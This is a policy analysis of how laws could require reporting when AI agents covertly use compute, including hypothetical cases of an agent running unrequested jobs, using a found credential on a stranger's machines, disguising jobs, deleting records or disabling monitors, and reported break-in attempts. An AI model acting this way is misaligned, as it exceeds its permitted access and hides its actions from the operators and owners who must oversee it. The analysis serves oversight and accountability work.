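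Requiring every deployer to report would be expensive. Sidhu and colleagues note that wider mandatory reporting may burden both the companies that file reports and the authorities that receive them, particularly if people have to read them. Exempting small firms would reduce this burden, but it would also exclude some of the firms most likely to notice an agent's undisclosed use of computing resources, since a $2,400 job stands out far more on a small firm's cloud bill than on a large one's.

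A lighter duty would require a deployer only to pass on what it had already noticed. The deployer would tell the developer, which would decide whether to tell the regulator. Article 26(5) of the EU AI Act works partly this way, although it also requires the deployer to inform the national authority. A ten-person company could comply by sending an email, without searching its logs. But this duty would reward deployers for not looking, and it would leave the decision to the developer, which has the most to lose from a report. Even so, unequal duties on deployers and developers seem better than a duty on developers alone, because in cases A and B the deployer may be the only one that knows its agent ran the job. In case C the developer is also the operator, so the duty can only fall on the developer.

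Outsiders could report too. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes taking incident reports from the parties that deal with an agent, such as the owner in case B. It also warns that agents may become good at writing false reports, which attackers could use to distract a regulator from a real incident. This risk is a reason to keep outsiders' reports voluntary, which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* describes as the usual arrangement in other fields.

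### Telling the owner of the machines

None of the AI laws or bills described so far requires the developer or deployer in case B to tell the owner of the machines. Older duties under contract terms or data-breach notification rules might require it.

A contract can be more precise than a statute. It can name the person to call, set a deadline in hours and list the logs that the other side must hand over. In case A, the deployer could ask for such a clause when it buys the agent. But contracts generally bind only the parties that sign them, and the owner in case B has no contract with the deployer. A developer could require its customers to notify any third party whose machines their agents enter. But the owner would probably never hear of that promise, and in many legal systems could not enforce it unless the contract gave the owner that right.

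Data-breach laws require a company to warn people even without a contract, because the company knows about the exposure, the people affected don't, and a warning lets them protect themselves. The same conditions hold in case B. But these laws place the duty on whoever held the exposed data, which in case B would be the owner rather than the deployer.

OpenAI's conduct suggests that established practice makes a difference. In November 2025 an attacker stole data about some of its users from Mixpanel, an analytics company. *'Transparency Is Important To Us'* (Kanchwala, 2025) reports that Mixpanel gave OpenAI the affected data on 25 November and that OpenAI had emailed users by the 27th. OpenAI took at least 29 days to email Australia about the Medicare breach. The Mixpanel case shows that the company can notify people within days, although that notice was easier to send because OpenAI had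 its users' addresses and the failure was another company's.

A notice may also fail to reach someone who can act on it. *Hacking is the least worrying part of OpenAI's Australia incident* (Hashim, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive met Australia's deputy prime minister on 1 September and one of its vice presidents met senior officials on 14 September, but neither appears to have mentioned the breach.

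Companies could fairly object to a duty to announce every visit, since their agents visit thousands of sites and owners would receive too many notices. The objection is much weaker if the duty covers only machines an agent had no permission to use. Companies could also fear that a notice would count as an admission of fault. A law could provide that it does not, as the European Commission has done for reports on its own form.

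Of the missing duties, notifying the owner of the resources seems the easiest to justify. The owner has paid for someone else's computing and may still have an exposed key, so the case for notice does not depend on the unproven claim that small breaches are early signs of large ones.

### Confidential or public reports

A company will write a more cautious report if it expects the report to be made public. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* says companies may hesitate to report for fear of damaging their reputations, and suggests that confidentiality could reduce the problem. SB 53 and Moran's bill both keep incident reports out of public records. Confidentiality also helps security, because a detailed report can reveal an unfixed flaw. The experts that Pustozerova and colleagues consulted warned that reports could leak data and that attackers could target the reporting system.

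The case for making reports public is that outsiders otherwise cannot check what companies do. Twenty groups wrote in the September letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) that neither the public nor lawmakers have "any meaningful insight" into whether companies keep their own safety commitments. Companies rarely volunteer this information. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined 962 AI incidents in a public database and found only 48, about 5 per cent, tagged with a response from a developer, deployer or other party. The database may have missed some companies' responses.

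Public evidence also lets outsiders find what a company has missed or left out. On 16 September 2026 OpenAI published a reporting framework that "favors disclosure even when significance is uncertain", and disclosed several incidents the same day. Hashim points out that OpenAI did not mention the Medicare breach, which it had known about for a month. OpenAI could have argued that the Australian agency needed time to respond before the news came out. A week later the safety organisation Transluce published evidence of further attempted break-ins by OpenAI's agents, the earliest on 6 March.

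#### How aviation keeps reports confidential

Supporters of confidentiality most often cite NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which was created in response to a crash. In December 1974 the crew of a TWA flight approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, misunderstood a clearance, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake there and narrowly missed the mountaintop. That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). A report that left out the airline's name could still have given the TWA crew the warning they needed about the misleading clearance.

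ASRS therefore keeps reporters' identities confidential and publishes much of the content. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes the process. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others voluntarily submit reports. Two analysts screen each report within five working days and may telephone the reporter with questions. NASA then removes the identifying details, returns the strip with the reporter's name as proof of filing, and destroys the original report. The reports it selects for full analysis go into a database that anyone can search.

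The reporter also gets limited immunity. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it waives the fine or licence suspension if four conditions hold:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years;
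- the person filed within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

The words "should have known" would be useful in an AI law, because they can start the deadline even if the person never checked.

NASA received 106,087 reports in 2023. By April 2026 it was generally receiving more than 10,000 a month, about as many as the hypothetical company with 30,000 agents would file in a whole year. Over fifty years it has received more than 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 safety alerts, roughly one for every 280 reports. This is good evidence that people will report in large numbers when they trust the recipient, and that expert staff can screen what they send.

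The evidence that reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) prevent accidents is much weaker. NASA credits ASRS with considerable input into the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential activity at critical stages of a flight, but concedes that the number of accidents prevented is "unknowable". The number of reports does not measure danger. It fell by 39 per cent from 2019 to 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet. ASRS has no power to correct hazards itself, and outsiders cannot compare its summaries with what people wrote because NASA destroys the originals.

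Aviation's practice of removing names from reports also suits AI developers less well. It protects a pilot because there are many thousands of pilots. If only a handful of companies train frontier models, a description of the model or the task may be enough to identify the company.

#### Whether immunity protects the careless

Critics of immunity object that a careless company could escape the consequences by promptly filing a report. Supporters answer that evidence from other sources can still establish liability. How well this answers the objection depends on the kind of immunity.

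The FAA's waiver protects some careless people. A pilot who meets the four conditions faces no penalty, even if radar data prove a violation. Moran's bill would protect only the report and leave the penalty in place. But the bill is broader in that it would restrict the use of a report however serious the incident was, whereas the waiver excludes accidents and crimes.

Hugging Face found the intrusion into its systems itself, so there was plenty of independent evidence of the attack. In case B, the owner may have no evidence of whose agent ran the job except what the developer told the regulator. If that report is confidential and protected, the owner has nobody to sue. The reply to the critics is therefore much stronger when the law also requires companies to notify owners and preserve logs. The EU's six-month minimum for keeping logs may be too short, since Pustozerova and colleagues warn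 that it could expire before anyone recognises a compromise that built up gradually.

An independent investigator could also supply the missing evidence. *Beyond Training* (2026) relays a proposal by the legal scholar Chatzipanagiotis to separate reporting from liability under the EU AI Act and to set up independent investigation authorities, as aviation has done. These measures work best together, because separating reporting from liability without an investigator would leave victims worse off, and companies would be less frank if the investigator could use their reports to punish them.

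### Whistleblowers as a second channel

If a company files nothing, an employee may be the only person who can tell the authorities, but the risk to the employee can be large. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that in 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, put nearly $2 million in equity at stake by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former AI company employees complained in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower laws protect reports of lawbreaking, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

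#### What SB 53 protects

SB 53 partly addresses that complaint. According to LawAI, it works alongside California's general whistleblower law and protects two kinds of report.

| | Report of a broken law | Report of a catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Any employee | Only "covered employees", who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents |
| What the employee must reasonably believe | That the company broke a law, including SB 53 | That its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety |
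| Minimum harm | None | A risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
| Outside recipients | Any government or law enforcement agency | The Attorney General or a federal authority |

Employees can also go to a manager or to a colleague with authority to investigate. Under the statute, as reproduced by FindLaw, frontier developers may not use contracts to stop covered employees from making these disclosures. Large frontier developers must provide an anonymous internal channel, update the employee who made the report every month and brief the board every quarter.

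SB 53's whistleblower protections don't cover contractors, outside evaluators or anyone who goes to the press. Leaving out evaluators matters because outside firms run some of the tests in which agents have escaped. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing who qualifies. "Illusion" seems too strong, since any employee can report a breach of the law, including a failure to file an incident report.

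Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* also criticises the law for lacking proper remedies. LawAI reads the law more favourably. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue for damages, and the employer may then have to prove it had another reason for its action. The state's fine is only $10,000 per violation, which would not deter a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

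#### An employee who reports a $2,400 job

SB 53 gives little protection to someone who reports minor hidden compute use. In case C, a $2,400 job is far from a catastrophic risk, so the employee would need to point to a broken law. The best basis for that claim is the developer's own published safety framework. If a large frontier developer promised there to investigate every unrequested job and ignored this one, it may have broken SB 53, and any employee could report that. Without such a promise, the employee would probably have no protection.

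An employee has a better claim to protection in case B. Using a found key on a stranger's machines may violate hacking law, and the general California statute requires only reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred. The statute covers both the developer's and the deployer's staff if they work under California law. The company might have a good defence because it never intended the break-in, but the employee's belief could still be reasonable. The statute protects reports made to the authorities or within the company, so an employee who wrote directly to the owner of the machines could lose protection.

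In case A, the deployer has lost only its own money and probably nobody has broken a law, so an employee who told a regulator would be taking a risk.

Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill from May 2025, would cover reports of any "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. Sayidali and colleagues consider this much broader than SB 53's threshold, and note that courts have not interpreted the phrase as requiring a catastrophe. A version that Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill would extend protection to contractors. Neither version would clearly protect someone who reported one cheap computing job. An employee would have a stronger argument if the agent had defeated the company's monitoring to run the job.

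### Evidence that would settle these disputes

To help decide whether developers or deployers should report, researchers could sample incidents involving deployed agents and record who noticed each one first. If developers had already seen most of what deployers noticed, requiring deployers to report would add little. A trial with small firms could measure how many hours the lighter reporting duty takes.

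**Notice to owners.** It would be useful to know how many owners already knew whose agent had used their machines, and how many cancelled a key or found further damage after being told. If few did either after being told, the practical case for notice would be weaker. The argument that owners are entitled to know would be unaffected, because it depends on values.

**Publicity.** California officials could compare a developer's confidential report of an incident with its public account. If the confidential versions regularly contained more about causes and failed safeguards, confidentiality would be making reports franker. It would also help to know whether other companies fixed the same fault after an anonymised alert. If they did, the public would have less need to know which developer was involved.

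**Immunity.** If Congress adopted Moran's protections, researchers could count the lawsuits and enforcement cases that failed because the only evidence was a protected report. They could also check whether developers reported more incidents, and in more detail, than they had under state laws without those protections.

**Whistleblowers.** California's Attorney General could publish how many employ
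reports concerned incidents that the company had not reported. A high number would show that the second channel was needed, but a low number could mean either that companies report what they should or that employees are afraid to speak. An anonymous survey of staff, contractors and evaluators could help distinguish between these explanations.

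## How a reporting rule could cover hidden use of compute

No law, bill or promise described so far would clearly require anyone to report the $2,400 job in all three invented cases. The table assumes that the rules cover the agent's model and that its developer knows about the job.

| Rules | Case A (the deployer's cloud account) | Case B (another company's machines) | Case C (the developer's own cluster) |
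|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | No | No | Only if the agent deceived the developer in a way that showed materially greater catastrophic risk |
| Existing cybersecurity, securities and data-breach law | No | Possibly, by the owner of the machines | Only if investors would care |
| EU AI Act | No | Possibly, if the access counts as a serious breach | Probably not |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | Only if the agent disguised the job | Yes | Only if the agent got past a limit or disguised the job |
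| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Probably not | Only if it counts as loss of control | Only if it counts as loss of control or sufficiently dangerous deception |
| Voluntary promises | No | Perhaps, to the company's own board | At most, to the company's own board |

Misuse of permitted access is the widest gap. In cases A and C the agent was allowed to use the machines, so a test for unauthorised access would not detect the misuse. Such misuse can cause damage. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) mentions an agent that had permission to log in to a user's computer and altered the system until the machine was unusable.

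The loss is also far below most harm thresholds, and the main AI laws do not add small losses together. Gomez and colleagues point out that SB 53 refers to "a single incident" and that the EU AI Act has no working method for detecting patterns. Internal use is a third gap because, in case C, nobody outside the company has a bill or a log. Finally, deployers mostly have no duty to report.

### Defining the conduct without proving intent

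The rule below is an illustration. Nobody has proposed it in this form, but most of its parts come from existing laws, bills and published proposals. Its dollar figures are round numbers that make the rule easy to test.

An agent's use of compute, storage, accounts or money would be covert if both of these were true:

- **No request.** Nobody approved the use beforehand, and it either did not serve the assigned task or exceeded the operator's written spending limit. If the operator wrote no limit, $500 per task would apply.
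- **No notice.** Nobody working for the operator received a message within 24 hours of the start saying what the agent was using and roughly how much. A line in a log would not count as a message.

Neither condition depends on what the agent was trying to do. Gomez and colleagues left intent out of their own criteria because people can rarely establish it when they first assess an incident. They cite the World Health Organization's rules, which require countries to report certain outbreaks whether the cause is natural or deliberate. The spending limit still allows ordinary initiative, such as a coding agent starting a $2 test server without telling anyone.

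This definition does not fully cover case B. An agent could run a job on a stranger's machines and say so in its summary, so its operator would know but the machines' owner would not. The rule therefore also covers any use of another party's system without that party's permission, whoever the agent told. Loading a public web page would not count, since the owner has opened it to visitors.

### Five possible thresholds

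**Cost** is easy to check when somebody receives a bill. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) sets reporting thresholds for financial firms under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), including a loss of more than €100,000. Firms must count staff time, legal advice and forensic work toward that loss. That seems right for agents too, since investigating a $2,400 job could easily cost more than the job. But prices vary between chips, and a developer that owns its cluster gets no bill.

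A rule could measure use in processor-hours even when there is no bill, but an hour on an old chip would count the same as an hour on a much faster one. A reasonable compromise is to multiply the hours by the chip's published rental price, even when the company owns the chip.

Repetition matters because one fault can cause many small losses. Both DORA and NIS2 count small incidents together if they share an apparent cause and recur within six months, and DORA requires most firms to check for this every month. Deciding what counts as the same cause is difficult.

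A rule based on **use of another party's system** would take little judgement to apply, and nobody would have to price the compute. It would cover case B whatever the compute cost, but would miss cases A and C.

**Signs of concealment** could appear in any of the three cases. To avoid arguments about purpose, a rule can list acts that leave evidence: giving a job a false description, altering or deleting a record, disabling a monitor, or getting past a technical limit. Failing to mention a job would not count as concealment. Unlike the deception clause in the state laws, the illustrative rule would not require materially increased catastrophic risk.

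No single threshold covers all the cases worth reporting, so the rule combines them.

### Prompt reports and quarterly totals

A company would have to send a **prompt report** within 72 hours if an agent did any of the following:

- used another party's system, account or credential without that party's permission, at any cost;
- used resources covertly and concealed it by one of the acts listed above;
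- used more than $50,000 of resources covertly, in one event or in several with the same apparent cause within six months.

The 72 hours would start when the company had facts supporting a reasonable belief that the agent had done one of these things. The company would not also have to believe that the event was a critical safety incident, as it would in New York. New York's 24-hour deadline for imminent danger to life could remain.

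The company would report all other covert use as **quarterly totals**: the number of events, the processor-hours, their value, and, for comparison, the total computing by its agents. The schedule matches California's quarterly summaries of risk from internal use. The format has a precedent in finance, where the European Commission (2025) requires information on recurring small incidents "in an aggregated form".

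Developers would send both prompt and quarterly reports, including for internal use and training. Deployers would send prompt reports to the regulator and the developer, but only about events they had noticed. They would not have to search their logs or file every quarter. They would also tell the developer about any other covert use they noticed above $1,000, and the developer would add it to its totals. If a deployer ran an open model with no developer to tell, the deployer's smaller events would go unreported.

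Whoever reported the use of another party's system would also have to notify the owner within the same 72 hours. The report to the regulator would have the same protection against use in court that the AI Incident Reporting Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, offers developers. The notice to the owner would not be protected, so the owner in case B could use it to recover the $2,400. A developer that failed to report could be fined up to $1 million, as in California. A deployer could be fined only for knowingly failing to report promptly.

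### What existing forms leave out

A regulator would have to change the main existing forms to use them for this rule, because none has a field for the amount of compute an agent used. The table compares the European Commission's draft *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025) with two proposals. The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) lists 29 criteria selected from 88 candidates. The other proposal, by Ezell and colleagues, covers what companies should report or keep for investigators.

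| Information | Commission's draft form | OECD framework | Ezell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor-hours used | No field | No field | Not listed |
| Cost | No field | Optional, under "economic losses" | Not listed |
| How the agent got access | No field | No field | Companies keep it for investigators |
| Model or system version | Yes | Optional | Yes |
| Date of the event | Yes | Optional | Yes, in the logs |

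A company could put the missing details in a free-text description, but a regulator could not easily add those up. The Commission's form has fields for a serial number, a lot number and a firmware version, so it looks better suited to physical products than to agents. Its separate form for general-purpose models follows the Code of Practice, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The Code's list of what a report should contain does not single out compute either.

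The OECD framework may be the best place to add a field for hidden use of compute. In its draft guidance on the AI Act, the European Commission (2025) aims to align with that framework wherever possible, so the new field could also end up in EU forms.

The Commission's form lets a company file an initial report and later close the case as "non-reportable", with its reasons. This feature is worth copying because it would help a company that has 72 hours to report but is not yet sure what happened.

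A prompt report under the illustrative rule would contain:

- the dates when the use began and ended and when the company discovered it;
- the exact model and system version, and the tools the agent was using;
- whose resources the agent used, and whether the owner knows;
- how the agent got access;
- the processor-hours, type of chip, storage and money involved, with estimates where necessary;
- what the operator had asked for and what notice the agent gave;
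- any sign of concealment;
- whether the event involved internal use, an item already on New York's list, as IRMI, an insurance publisher, records;
- the likely cause, if known.

Ezell and colleagues suggest categories for the item on access, such as a credential from the user, a credential from the developer and an account the agent created. Case B needs another category, for a credential the agent found.

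Checking for repetition means looking for a common cause over six months, so the rule would also require companies to keep activity logs for that long. According to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic normally stored a model's inputs and outputs for 30 days in 2025, which is too short for this check, and some customers could arrange for it to store none. Companies could remove personal details from what they reported.

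### The three cases under the rule

In **case A**, the deployer notices the $2,400 charge on its bill. Because the charge is above $1,000, the deployer emails the developer, which adds one event and 800 processor-hours to its quarterly total. The regulator doesn't receive a separate report. If the agent had labelled the job "nightly tests", the deployer would have to send a prompt report.

**Case B** requires a prompt report, whatever the job cost. If the deployer discovers the job at noon on 10 March, it must tell the regulator, the developer and the owner by noon on 13 March. If only the developer discovers it, the developer has the same 72 hours to report it. The owner can then cancel the key and seek repayment.

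In **case C**, the developer values its 800 processor-hours at $3 each and adds them to the quarterly total. A regulator would learn almost nothing from one such job, but 21 with the same cause in six months would be worth $50,400 and require a prompt report. A single job would also require a prompt report if the agent had disguised it or got past a limit to run it.

### Trying to break the rule

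#### A forgotten test job

Suppose an engineer approves a test on 16 processors and forgets about it for three weeks. The test uses 8,064 processor-hours, worth $24,192. Because the engineer approved the test, the rule requires no report. This seems right, since the mistake was the engineer's.

But a company could then explain away any hidden job as a forgotten test, so the rule needs to require that approval be recorded before the job starts. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024), which sets the NIS2 thresholds for cloud providers, similarly excludes the "planned consequences of scheduled maintenance". If the record shows that the engineer approved only one hour, nobody requested the other 8,048 processor-hours, and they belong in the quarterly total unless the agent sent a message about them.

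#### A faulty retry loop

An agent rents one processor for an hour at $3. The confirmation gets lost, so the software around the model repeats the order 2,000 times and spends $6,000. The model behaved normally, but the operator lost money without being asked or notified. Under the rule, the orders count as one event because they share a cause, and that event goes in the quarterly total.

The loss would pass $50,000 after about 16,700 repeats, and an official would then have to read a prompt report about an ordinary software bug. This is a weakness, but exempting bugs would be worse because companies would have a reason to call every unexplained job a bug. A box marked "software fault" would at least let officials sort such reports quickly.

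#### A large loss in small pieces

The rule still applies when an agent causes a loss of $480,000 through 200 jobs of $2,400 each, if the jobs share an apparent cause, because the 21st job brings the total past the threshold. This is also true if each job affects a different deployer and all of them notice, because each deployer tells the developer, who can add the losses together.

The rule fails if the same loss comes from 600 jobs of $800, each at a different deployer. Each job is below the $1,000 minimum, so no deployer has to report it. The developer might find the pattern in its own logs, but only if it checks them. Removing the minimum would close this gap but would also produce many more emails about trivial sums.

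A company could also claim that the jobs had different causes. The rule could presume a common cause when the same model version did the same kind of thing, unless the company shows otherwise. Even then, 20 jobs every six months would stay just below the threshold indefinitely. They would still appear in the quarterly totals, adding about $24,000 to each.

Gomez and colleagues propose a better test for slow losses like these, which is to watch for an abnormal change in the rate, as banks do with fraud. But regulators would first need enough data to know what is normal. Until then, each developer would in effect choose its own baseline.

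### What each of the five views would reject

Defenders of California's high threshold would oppose requiring prompt reports of incidents that cause no serious harm, because trivial reports could bury urgent ones. The quarterly totals would partly address this objection, since four filings could replace most of the 11,000 yearly reports in the earlier example. Small deployers would still have a new reporting duty, which California's lawmakers deliberately avoided imposing.

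Those who think **existing law is enough** would object to a separate report on case B because the owner may already have to report the intrusion under cybersecurity law. Exempting anyone who had already sent a regulator the same information would answer much of that objection. They would find it harder to justify not telling the owner whose agent it was.

Supporters of the EU's approach would probably dislike the fixed figures. A $50,000 threshold may become outdated after a few years of falling chip prices, whereas a regulator can reinterpret "serious harm" in new guidance. They might also oppose covering training, because the AI Act exempts research before release.

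Supporters of **reporting the behaviour itself** would find the rule too narrow. An agent that tries a stolen password and fails has used almost none of the owner's resources, so the rule may not cover the attempt, but Moran's bill would. They could also object that the quarterly totals would hide the details of an unusual $2,400 job that might have been an early warning.

Supporters of voluntary disclosure would reject the deadlines and fines, because a company that fears a penalty may report less. They would object most to the unprotected notice to the owner, since it could become the main evidence in a lawsuit. A company could still adopt the report's contents and the quarterly totals without a law.
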